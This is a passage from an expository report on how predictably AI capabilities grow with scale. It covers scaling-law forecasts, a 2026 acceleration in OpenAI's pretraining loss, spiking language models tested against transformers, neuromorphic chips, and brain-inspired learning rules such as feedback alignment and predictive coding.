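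The text on which researchers measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, models trained on the web collection RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on another collection, C4, when researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. The choice of text could therefore also reverse a comparison between a spiking network and a transformer.

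Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predict task scores directly from the training budget, instead of predicting loss first and then scores from loss. With a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, they found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the two-step method. The GPT-4 team used a similar approach for code. The result probably contradicts the 39% figure less than it seems to, because fixing the ratio removes one source of variation and models tend to improve steadily on popular benchmarks.

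Loss is least reliable for comparing models that were trained differently. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, by their loss on ordinary web text. They compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. On three of the tests it was only 0.25.

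The researchers instead gave each model a worked solution to a test problem and recorded its predictions at every token. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has the steps before them. The researchers calculated 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions. The best single statistic reached a correlation of 0.54, and a combination reached 0.81 on tests not used to fit it. In forecasts within a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, the method had roughly half the error of the other methods. The model's predictions therefore already contain much of the information needed to forecast its performance on a task, but averaging over general text loses it.

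Two other methods try to recover what the average hides. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy because it treats average loss as enough to determine every task score. It instead trains a small network to predict a range of likely accuracies from a model's losses on individual tokens and its scores so far. The network needs a training run already in progress, so it is of little use for forecasting a model whose training hasn't begun. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with tests on which small models score zero. It adds hints to the questions so that weaker models get some of them right, fits a formula relating scores to both compute and the amount of hinting, and then extrapolates to a larger model with no hints. This gives forecasters some signal before the ability appears, provided that the task can be made easier by degrees and that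 at least one model in the family has some success with hints.

### The break in 2026

A change of training method can spoil a forecast even when the fit to earlier models is good. A large example appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for good answers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt pretraining loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress.

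*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the old line would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 over the nine months after the break, but at the new rate the fall is nearly 0.12. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, since each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

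The earlier line did not reflect much of a trend, though. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it. A straight line through one early drop and a long plateau has a gentle slope that hardly any individual model followed.

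Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens would raise the loss per token and could make real progress look like a plateau. The held-out sample is also small, and because it consists of code, a developer could lower this loss by training on a larger share of code, which may not improve other abilities. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and a sevenfold change would be a lot for these effects to explain.

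If the acceleration is real, one possible cause is that research itself has sped up, perhaps with AI's help. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prefers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing power that was already available, so the acceleration might not last. The published points cannot show which explanation is right, partly because the chart shows dates and leaves out compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training operations.

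Without that plot, it would be wrong to say that scaling laws failed in 2026. The formula predicts how a given recipe will perform from the model's size and the amount of text, and it has no term for the date. A line drawn through successive releases mixes growth in compute with changes in data, architecture and training method. OpenAI's researchers may have forecast each of these models accurately from small runs with the new recipe. The forecast that failed extrapolated a trend over time, as outsiders usually have to do.

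Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but has drawbacks as the basis for the shared development limits Pachocki had proposed. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is concerned that developers held to a limit on pretraining could get more out of reinforcement learning instead, or spend the time finding better training methods. Either would make forecasts based on the old methods less reliable.

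Architecture may account for only a modest part of the improvement in how models are trained. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations using up to 10^19 operations. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering probably matters more for small models, and that the main value of many architectural changes was to make very large training runs possible. Even so, a forecast of 2025 based on the 2019 recipe would have missed most of the improvement, although the basic architecture remained a transformer throughout.

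Reinforcement learning also makes capability harder to forecast from pretraining loss, because it improves a model after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss and measures of capability also broke from their trends at different times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, kept to a single straight line. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist dates the change for OpenAI to mid-to-late 2024, when the slope of Epoch's capability index roughly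 doubled. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in 2024, and when it began to fall quickly in 2026, the capability indices showed no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have hypothesized that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning. Whatever the cause, for several years a forecaster could not have used the loss of OpenAI's models to predict when their capabilities would accelerate.

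### Why loss follows a power law at all

Whether to expect a brain-inspired design to scale as regularly as a transformer depends on why transformers scale regularly. A common explanation is that the regularity comes from the data, since natural language is full of power laws. Under Zipf's law, for example, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In simple mathematical models of learning, power laws in the data produce power laws in the loss.

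Eric Michaud and colleagues developed a related explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, that the $k$-th most common skill is needed at a rate proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that a model learns the common ones first. After it has learned $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

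which is a power law in $n$. Every skill arrives suddenly, and the total still falls smoothly. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the model already has 1,000 skills, the next one removes only about 0.05% of the remaining avoidable loss, far too little to notice on a loss curve. If the theory is right, smooth loss and sudden abilities are both to be expected, and a better fit to the loss curve would not help anyone see which skill comes next.

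Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data doesn't contain one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. The links were spread fairly evenly, so no small set of points dominated the way common words dominate English. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point, and the loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. An exponential curve, the alternative they tried, had about 7 times the squared error for model size and 24 times for data.

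Scaling laws therefore don't require power laws in the data, though such power laws may still shape scaling in real language. The result also suggests that part of the regularity has little to do with neural networks. The paper shows that a program could learn these sequences just by counting how often each point follows each other point. Its expected loss would be close to $E + B/D$, a power law with an exponent of 1, because errors in the estimated frequencies shrink with the square root of the sample size and the loss depends on the square of those errors.

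The training data seems to influence the exponents. The researchers trained the same kind of transformer on ordinary web text and then on text from progressively simpler language models, down to a table of which word tends to follow which. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5, but the exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler. So $a$ in the scaling law can't be a property of the architecture alone, and fitting it for a spiking network on one text would not give its value on another.

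The training method affects how regular a model's growth appears. In the small transformers that Lourie and colleagues trained, choosing settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error of the extrapolation. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training cut it by 98%. Without that step, a researcher might have mistakenly attributed the irregularity to the architecture.

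Architecture may still matter. Barkeshli and colleagues trained only transformers, so their experiments do not show whether a very different design would follow the same kind of law. Training a spiking network on the same random walks would help test this with fairly little compute, since some of their scaling laws were already visible at 10^13 to 10^16 operations. The evidence suggests, though it does not establish, that a network that learns to predict sequences by gradually reducing its error should have a fairly smooth loss curve, whether or not its units resemble neurons. If so, a smooth curve from a spiking language model would be weak evidence that imitating the brain makes growth more predictable. This expectation is less secure for networks with very different learning rules, and it does not apply to a simulated nervous system that does not learn.

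### Three sources of forecast error

A forecast of a task score needs a recipe $R$, a formula for the loss that recipe produces, and a rule $g$ for converting loss into a score:

$$\hat S = g_R\big(L_R(N,D)\big).$$

Error of scale comes from extrapolating $L_R$ to a larger model trained with the same recipe. For transformers this is the smallest problem, as the GPT-4 loss forecast showed, and developers can reduce it by tuning their pilot runs better and using a formula that includes a floor on the loss.

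Error of recipe appears when developers change $R$ after the fit. More runs with the old recipe don't reduce this error, because they only refine the forecast for models built with that recipe. Small runs with the new recipe can reduce it, but only people who already have that recipe can make them. A laboratory forecasting its next model therefore has an advantage over an outsider forecasting the models of five years from now.

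Using $g_R$ to translate loss into capability can introduce a large error even if the loss forecast is perfect. This error depends partly on the training recipe, since reinforcement learning can change what a model does with the same pretraining loss.

A brain-inspired design might do better than the transformer on one of these and worse on another, so a comparison has to score them separately. Error of recipe is likely to be the hardest to judge for a young design, because its developers are still changing the units, the learning rule and the training settings, and each change can make an earlier scaling law a poor guide to later models.

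## Spiking language models tested against transformers

Spiking language models offer the most direct test of whether a brain-inspired design's capabilities grow more regularly than a transformer's, because researchers can train both on the same text and measure both in nats. Few existing models are useful for this test. Some teams converted a finished transformer to spikes, so the abilities came from the transformer. Others trained a spiking network from scratch, but at only one or two sizes. Most of the evidence on regularity comes from one 2026 study that trained spiking models and transformers side by side at several sizes and training budgets.

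### How a spiking network learns

*SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) describes a language model with leaky integrate-and-fire units. Each unit keeps 95% of its running total from one step to the next and fires when the total reaches 1. With a constant input of 0.3, the total goes 0.30, 0.59, 0.86, 1.11, so the unit fires on the fourth step and starts again from zero. A constant input below 0.05 never makes it fire, because the leak cancels the input before the total reaches 1.

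This all-or-nothing output is a problem for backpropagation because a slight change in a weight usually does not change whether a unit fires. The slope of the output is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies slopes as it works back through the network, so a zero anywhere in the chain stops the training signal from reaching earlier weights.

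Surrogate gradients get around this with a deliberate inaccuracy. The network uses real spikes when it makes a prediction, but when the training program works backwards, it replaces the true slope with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. With $u$ for the running total and $\theta$ for the threshold, Liu's version is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4(u-\theta)^2}.$$

The slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.5 when the total is 0.5 away from it, and 0.2 when the total is 1 away. Weights that feed a neuron close to firing therefore change the most.

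This is still backpropagation, so these networks use brain-like units but not the brain's way of learning. The method also adds a way for training to fail, because a unit far below its firing threshold may get almost no training signal and stay silent. In *The Sparsity Ceiling*, Wang (2026) reports this failure across an entire image classifier. A simple penalty on firing silenced the network and reduced its accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

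### Three designs at four budgets

In the side-by-side study, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Dan Saunders, Benjamin Ren and Catherine He compared a transformer, an ordinary RWKV model and a spiking RWKV model of the SpikeGPT type. The ordinary RWKV model lets them separate the effect of replacing attention from the effect of adding spikes. All three designs used the same educational web text, batch size, training schedule and evaluation, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each. This meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, although the two non-spiking designs had only one seed per configuration.

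The study uses the IsoFLOP method, which DeepMind's Chinchilla team introduced. The researcher fixes a compute budget and trains models of several sizes with it. Models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large see too little text, so the loss traces a U shape. At 3 × 10^18 operations, for example, the spiking models had these losses:

| Weights (millions) | 92 | 139 | 215 | 376 | 640 |
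|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 3.487 | 3.348 | 3.298 | 3.256 | 3.302 |

The researcher fits a parabola to the losses against the logarithm of model size and takes the size at its lowest point as the best for that compute budget, here 349 million weights. Repeating this at each budget shows how the best size grows with compute.

For the spiking models, the best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.556}$. With ten times the compute, the best model has about 3.6 times as many weights and trains on about 2.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team had found an exponent of about 0.5 for transformers, and Saunders, Ren and He conclude that spiking does not change how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and training data. But Hoffmann's models were much larger, and the paper gives no exponent for the transformers in its own study.

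The exponent is also less certain than three decimal places suggest. It is 0.556 when the weight count includes both the input and output vocabulary tables, 0.624 when it includes only the output table, and 0.748 when it includes neither. That range covers almost the whole gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's recommendations for transformers. The exponent also rises as larger budgets are included, from 0.454 with the two smallest to 0.537 with the three smallest, and it was still rising at the largest budget tested.

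Although the exponents are similar, the best ratio of training tokens to weights may differ. The best spiking model at 10^19 operations trained on about 3.5 tokens per weight, whereas Chinchilla trained on 20. The vocabulary tables may explain some of this, since they make up a large share of a small model's weights. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the spikes without the best sizes for the study's own transformers.

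### The forecast at 10^20 operations

Saunders, Ren and He tested their extrapolation out of sample by training one more spiking model with 10^20 operations, ten times their previous largest budget. The model had about 2.44 billion weights and trained on 7.1 billion tokens. The extrapolation from the four smaller budgets predicted a loss of 2.74 nats, and the model reached 2.76.

An error of 0.02 nats is small, but the paper does not state which formula produced the 2.74, and the choice matters. Fitting four simple formulas to the paper's own best losses (3.701, 3.441, 3.256 and 3.062) gives very different forecasts:

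| Formula | Forecast at 10^20 (nats) | Error against 2.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the logarithm of compute | 2.63 | −0.13 |
| Power law with no floor | 2.70 | −0.06 |
| Power law with a floor of 1.7 | 2.76 | 0.00 |
| Power law with a floor of 2.7 | 2.89 | +0.13 |

A floor of 1.7 gives the right answer, but the four budgets gave a forecaster no reason to choose it. The paper's only estimate of the floor is about 2.7, from a separate fit to all 19 runs, and it gives one of the two worst forecasts. That floor cannot be the limit set by the text itself, because the transformer in the same study reached 2.671. It could be a limit of the spiking design, in which case the large model had almost reached it. More likely, 19 runs are too few to determine the formula's five adjustable constants. The researchers call the fit degenerate, meaning that many combinations of constants fit about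 equally well.

The run therefore shows that a spiking model's loss kept falling at roughly the expected rate when compute increased another tenfold. It is weaker evidence that anyone can forecast that loss to within 0.02 nats. GPT-4's developers forecast its loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, which is a much larger extrapolation than the tenfold one here.

### Does the cost of spiking keep falling?

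Saunders, Ren and He also report that replacing the transformer with ordinary RWKV raises loss by about 0.16 nats at every compute budget. Adding spikes raises loss by more, but they found that this effect shrinks steadily, from 0.34 nats at the smallest budget to 0.23 at the largest, or about 0.075 nats for every tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the effect would vanish at around 10^22 operations.

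The paper's tables do not agree on this. The table that compares the three designs lists best losses of 3.482 and 3.296 for the spiking model at the two middle budgets. Both are about 0.04 nats worse than runs the researchers had already completed at those budgets, which reached 3.441 and 3.256. A parabola's lowest point can lie slightly above the best single run, but a separate table of fitted optima gives 3.441 and 3.256 for the same two quantities. Using those values changes the trend:

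| Compute | Transformer | Ordinary RWKV | Spiking RWKV, as compared | Spiking RWKV, fitted optimum | Cost of spiking, reported | Cost of spiking, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 3.701 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 3.441 | 0.305 | 0.264 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 3.256 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 3.062 | 0.225 | 0.227 |

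On the recomputed figures, the gap between the spiking model and ordinary RWKV shrinks quickly at first and then stops shrinking. If the best single runs replace the fitted optima, the last value is 0.216 instead of 0.227, so a slow decline is still possible. The paper lists individual runs only for the spiking model. The middle values for ordinary RWKV could contain a similar mistake, and correcting it would bring back the steady decline. No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared. For now, the data are consistent with both a gap that will close and one that will stay at about 0.2 nats.

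The transformer would need about 6 × 10^18 operations to reach the spiking model's 2.76 nats, estimated by interpolating between its results. That is roughly a seventeenth of what the spiking model used. The count treats every unit as active at every step, so it doesn't subtract any work that special hardware could skip.

### Is the spiking curve more regular?

A design could perform worse than a transformer at every budget and still be easier to forecast, so the size of the gap does not settle whether growth is predictable. As a small test of predictability using the same table, we fitted a power law with no floor to the three smaller budgets and compared its forecast for 10^19 operations with the actual result. The forecast was 0.050 nats too high for the transformer and 0.032 too high for ordinary RWKV. For the spiking model, it was 0.023 too low with the fitted optima, or 0.041 too high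 with the values in the comparison table.

The spiking model was slightly more predictable than the transformer, but I put little weight on the difference. Most of the transformer's error comes from its result at 3 × 10^18 operations, which is a little above the trend of its other results and could have been caused by one poorly tuned run. Ordinary RWKV, which has no spikes, was also more predictable than the transformer. Nobody trained the two non-spiking designs at 10^20 operations, so the three can't be compared over a wider range of training compute.

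The three curves also have similar slopes. In simple power laws fitted to all four budgets, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 10.9% for the transformer, 10.5% for ordinary RWKV and 11.6% for the spiking model. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of language models' scaling laws, while the coefficients depend on the architecture and the data. Their argument is about today's large language models, and part of it relies on how transformer layers combine. The spiking result still looks similar to what they describe, because the curve has about the same slope but a higher loss. If this holds at larger scales, adding spikes makes a model less efficient but leaves its loss about as easy to forecast.

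### Other spiking models trained from scratch

Liu's SymbolicLight has a much smaller gap. Four versions with 194 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, had an average perplexity of 8.90. A similar-sized copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, an early transformer, reached 8.27 on the same data. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the gap in loss is the natural log of the ratio of the two perplexities, or only 0.07 nats. The spread among the four spiking runs was equivalent to about 0.002 nats.

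The gap is probably small largely because parts of SymbolicLight do not spike. A continuous signal runs through the whole network and feeds its attention, and spikes control only some of the calculations. The comparison is also less reliable because Liu could not confirm that the test text was absent from the training data. Another GPT-2 model, slightly smaller and trained on other hardware, reached a perplexity of 6.97. Liu excludes it because only a summary of the result survives, but the difference between the two GPT-2 results is more than twice the gap between SymbolicLight and the chosen baseline. Liu also trained a version of SymbolicLight with about 0.87 billion weights, but on different data with a different tokenizer and no matching transformer, so the results at the two sizes can't be used to plot a scaling curve.

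A more strictly spiking design fell further behind its transformer baseline at the larger of two sizes. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt GPT-2 so that each unit fires at most once in a time window and carries its information in the timing of that spike. They trained both sizes from scratch. The model with 117 million weights had a perplexity of 40.4 on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 37.4 for ordinary GPT-2. With 1.5 billion weights, it was 26.6 against 20.4. The gap in loss grew from 0.08 to 0.27 nats. The baseline appears to be the GPT-2 that OpenAI released, which was trained on different text, so part of the difference may come from the data. Still, the gap moved in the opposite direction from the one Saunders, Ren and He reported, which suggests that a forecast of how much spiking worsens performance in one design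 would not carry over to another.

NeuronSpark's training depended heavily on the details of its design. In *NEURONSPARK*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained this 1.16-billion-weight model from random starting weights. They report that in early trials, ordinary spiking units tended to fire at nearly every token or hardly ever, which made them useless. To fix this, they let each unit's leak, input strength and threshold depend on the current token. In a short trial without this feature, the loss fell to 7.06 and then rose to 7.69, while the full design was at 6.85 by the same step. Four other variants also failed to train properly.

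Forecasts for this design are prone to error because its recipe is still changing so much. Fixed units are not always unstable, though. Saunders, Ren and He used them on a different backbone, in models of up to 2.44 billion weights, and reported no instability. Transformer researchers presumably also had failures they never published, so we can't conclude from one young design's failed variants that spiking networks are inherently harder to train.

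NeuronSpark also has the most impressive task score in this group. It averaged 40.0% on eight tests after training on 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia-1B, a transformer of similar size, averaged 33.2% after the same number of tokens and 42.0% after its full 300 billion. This is weak evidence that NeuronSpark learns faster, because the two models trained on different text and the 33.2% comes from a snapshot taken less than 1% of the way through a long run. More than a third of NeuronSpark's lead over that snapshot comes from BoolQ, where it scored 60%, slightly less than the 62% or so that a model can get by always answering yes.

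The amount of training is also unclear. With the paper's stated batch of about a million tokens, 2.1 billion tokens would take about 2,000 steps, but the training log runs to 479,000, possibly because it counts smaller steps. Either way, this was one run at one model size, so it gives no learning curve to extrapolate.

### Models that inherit a transformer's abilities

The largest spiking language models start from a trained transformer. For *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced most of the attention with forms that need less computation and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens, roughly 2% of the data they say a comparable model would need from scratch. Their units also differ greatly from the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The team removed the leak, a feature that makes training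 slower and less stable, and converted each continuous signal to a whole number of spikes in one step. On an ordinary processor, the model uses those whole numbers directly.

The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), starts from Qwen3-4B and needed only 14 billion tokens of further pretraining. It kept more than 95% of Qwen3-4B's average score on general benchmarks, and the spike coding itself accounted for a loss of only 0.69%. This is useful engineering, but SpikingBrain got its ability to do arithmetic and write code from Qwen, so plotting its scores against size would mostly show Qwen's capability growth.

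Converting language models of different sizes into spiking networks can show whether conversion gets harder with size. In *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks*, Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash (2025) converted GPT-2 models of increasing size and compared each one's text with the original's, character by character. Agreement fell from 88.3% to 84.9%, 75.4% and 71.8% as the models grew. These percentages measure how closely the copy follows the original, not its accuracy on a task.

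Measured more directly, by perplexity, the converted models improved with size, from 21.8 at 117 million weights to 19.7 at 345 million and 18.1 at 763 million. The originals improved faster, from 17.1 to 14.4 and 12.7, so the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.36 nats. Balaji and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to imperfect conversion of part of the network and to the limits of surrogate-gradient training. The gap may have grown partly because larger models usually have more layers through which small errors can build up, but three sizes are too few to reliably forecast the result for a larger model.

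### What a neuromorphic chip changes

Neuromorphic chips can save energy partly because processing a spike requires only addition, while an ordinary signal also requires multiplication. This reduces the energy needed to run a model but has little effect on how its loss falls with training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes final loss within one family of architectures as a predictable function of compute, data and model size, with hardware not among the variables.

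Suppose a new chip performs $k$ times as many operations for each unit of energy $J$. The scaling law in terms of energy is then

$$L = L_\infty + A\,(kJ)^{-\alpha}.$$

If a chip is $k$ times as efficient, the curve keeps the same floor and exponent but moves left by $\log k$ on a chart with energy on a logarithmic axis. A chip ten times as efficient lets a developer go a factor of ten further along the same curve, which could make a jump in ability come sooner but would not make it easier to predict.

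Even this assumes that the chip can do the training. Liu, Tang's team and both SpikingBrain teams trained their models on graphics processors, the usual hardware for transformers, where spikes save little energy. When Liu ran SymbolicLight on one, it produced 22.8 tokens per second to GPT-2's 91.5 and used an estimated three times as much energy per token. Most of the favourable figures come from simulations. For SpikingBrain2.0, Pan and colleagues simulated a chip that used 46.5% less power than a conventional 8-bit design. Tang's team tested NeuronSpark on a physical board, where it took 24 seconds to produce its first token and a transformer took 74. However, the transformer ran only on the board's general-purpose processor, while NeuronSpark also used custom circuits.

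Hardware could still affect the learning curve indirectly, if developers change the network to suit the chip. Wang tested one such change by training small character-level models to fire their units less often. With a target of 10%, the firing rate of a recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has read into a fixed set of units, fell only from 63% to 50%. A spiking transformer's rate fell from 27% to 2% with almost no change in loss. The transformer can fire this rarely because it keeps a separate record of every earlier token, but that record grows with the length of the text, and memory is scarce on neuromorphic chips.

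Wang explains the difference with a limit from information theory. If $H$ units each fire a fraction $\rho$ of the time, with $\rho$ below one half, their pattern of spikes can distinguish at most about $2^{H \cdot H_b(\rho)}$ situations, where

$$H_b(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

A hundred units that need to hold 50 bits must therefore fire at least 11% of the time. Consistent with this limit, the networks in Wang's tests on artificial copying tasks needed more firing when they had more to remember and less when they had more units. But the limit alone doesn't explain a floor of 50% in language, because it would require that rate only if the units had to store as much information as they possibly could. Difficulty in training seems likely to be part of the explanation. The spiking RWKV models of Saunders, Ren and He levelled off at a firing rate of about 36%, although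 SpikeGPT's design also keeps continuous internal signals, which Wang's limit does not cover.

Non-spiking models can also have sparse activity. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 82% of the signals inside the feed-forward layers were zero in one non-spiking language model and 93% in another. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses a penalty on activity to train a 370-million-weight model in which more of the signals are zero. If conventional designs can also leave most of their units idle, future chips may run them on little energy too, and lower energy use would then be weak evidence of which design resembles the brain.

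### Abilities remain almost untested

The scaling study measured only loss, so it provides no evidence on whether spiking models gain abilities with fewer sudden jumps. Its largest run used 10^20 operations, about 1/200 of the level at which GPT-3's arithmetic began to improve sharply.

The other models trained from scratch have only a few scores, at one or two sizes. SymbolicLight and its GPT-2 baseline differed by about one percentage point or less on five tests, but both scored close to chance on two of them. NeuronSpark scored 23% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Scores at chance give no indication of whether an ability will later appear gradually or suddenly.

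Zhao, Omidi and colleagues come closest to testing whether a spiking model has the same abilities as a transformer with the same loss. Their smaller one-spike model had a worse perplexity than GPT-2 but a higher average on common-sense questions (42.5% against 40.7%). It scored lower than GPT-2 (25.4% against 32.6%) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which often requires information from much earlier. At 1.5 billion weights, the LAMBADA gap was wider (39.4% against 51.2%), while the common-sense averages stayed within about two points of each other. The researchers suggest that small errors in spike timing build up over a long passage and do less harm in short questions.

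If they are right, a forecaster could not assume that spiking models gain an ability at the same loss as transformers, because the spikes would limit some abilities more than others. The different training text could also explain part of the pattern. Separating the two explanations would require training spiking models and transformers on the same text to the same loss, at enough sizes to show when each ability appears.

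## Brain-inspired learning rules and network designs

The spiking models trained from scratch copy the brain's pulses but still learn by backpropagation. A minority of researchers do the reverse, keeping ordinary artificial units and replacing the learning rule. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys many families of neural networks and finds that designers have tried very different ways of computing an answer, but the largest models still learn by backpropagation or close relatives of it.

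The learning rule may affect predictability more than the units do, since transformers' loss curves are probably smooth largely because training reduces their error gradually.

### Three rules in a small network

A learning rule has to work out how much each weight contributed to an error at the output. Take a chain with one unit in each layer:

$$h_1 = w_1 x, \qquad h_2 = w_2 h_1, \qquad \hat y = w_3 h_2.$$

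Let the input $x$ be 1 and the weights 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The output is 0.2. If the right answer is 1, the error $e = \hat y - y$ is −0.8.

Backpropagation starts with this error and multiplies it by each weight on the way back. The signal for the second layer is $w_3 e = -0.4$, and the signal for the first is $w_2 w_3 e = -0.32$. Each weight then changes in the direction opposite to its layer's signal, in proportion to the input it received.

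Real synapses carry signals one way, so to run backpropagation a brain would need a separate return path with a copy of every forward weight, and nobody knows how it could keep the copies up to date. This weight transport problem is the main biological objection to backpropagation. Backpropagation also requires the first layer to wait for a signal from every later layer before it can update, while real synapses seem to change locally and in parallel.

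Feedback alignment replaces the copied weights with fixed random ones. Its simplest form, direct feedback alignment (DFA), sends the output error straight to every hidden layer. Layer $l$ receives

$$\delta_l = (B_l\, e) \odot f'(a_l),$$

where $B_l$ is a random matrix that never changes, $a_l$ is the layer's total input, $f'$ is the slope of its units' response, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the chain, the slope is 1 and each $B_l$ is a single number. Suppose these numbers are −0.3 for the first layer and 0.4 for the second. The first layer's signal is then +0.24, which has the wrong sign, so $w_1$ shrinks when it should grow.

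The network still learns. With small steps, $w_1$ eventually becomes negative, which reverses the sign of $h_1$ and makes $w_2$ negative too. The error grows at first, from 0.8 to about 1.2, but training ends with weights of about −1.67, −0.88 and 0.68, which give the right answer. The first unit's effect on the output, $w_2 w_3$, is now negative, like its feedback weight. The forward weights have aligned with the random feedback, which gives the method its name.

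Predictive coding began as a theory of how the visual cortex works. Each layer has a value $z_l$ and an error, the difference between that value and what the layer below predicts. The network tries to make the total squared error small:

$$F = \tfrac12 \sum_{l=1}^{3} \left(z_l - w_l z_{l-1}\right)^2.$$

Training first fixes $z_0$ at the input and $z_3$ at the right answer, then lets the values in between settle. In the chain, $z_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and $z_2$ from 0.4 to 0.87. This spreads the original error over the layers as 0.23, 0.28 and 0.57. Each weight then changes by its own layer's error times its input. For a learning rate of 1, the three rules would make these changes at the first step:

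| Weight | Backpropagation | DFA | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | +0.32 | −0.24 | +0.23 |
| $w_2$ | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.21 |
| $w_3$ | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.49 |

Predictive coding moves every weight in the same direction as backpropagation because, once the network settles, each error equals the next layer's error multiplied by the weight between them. Each unit needs information only from its neighbours, but the standard version still uses the same weight in both directions, so it doesn't fully solve the weight transport problem.

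### How feedback alignment scales

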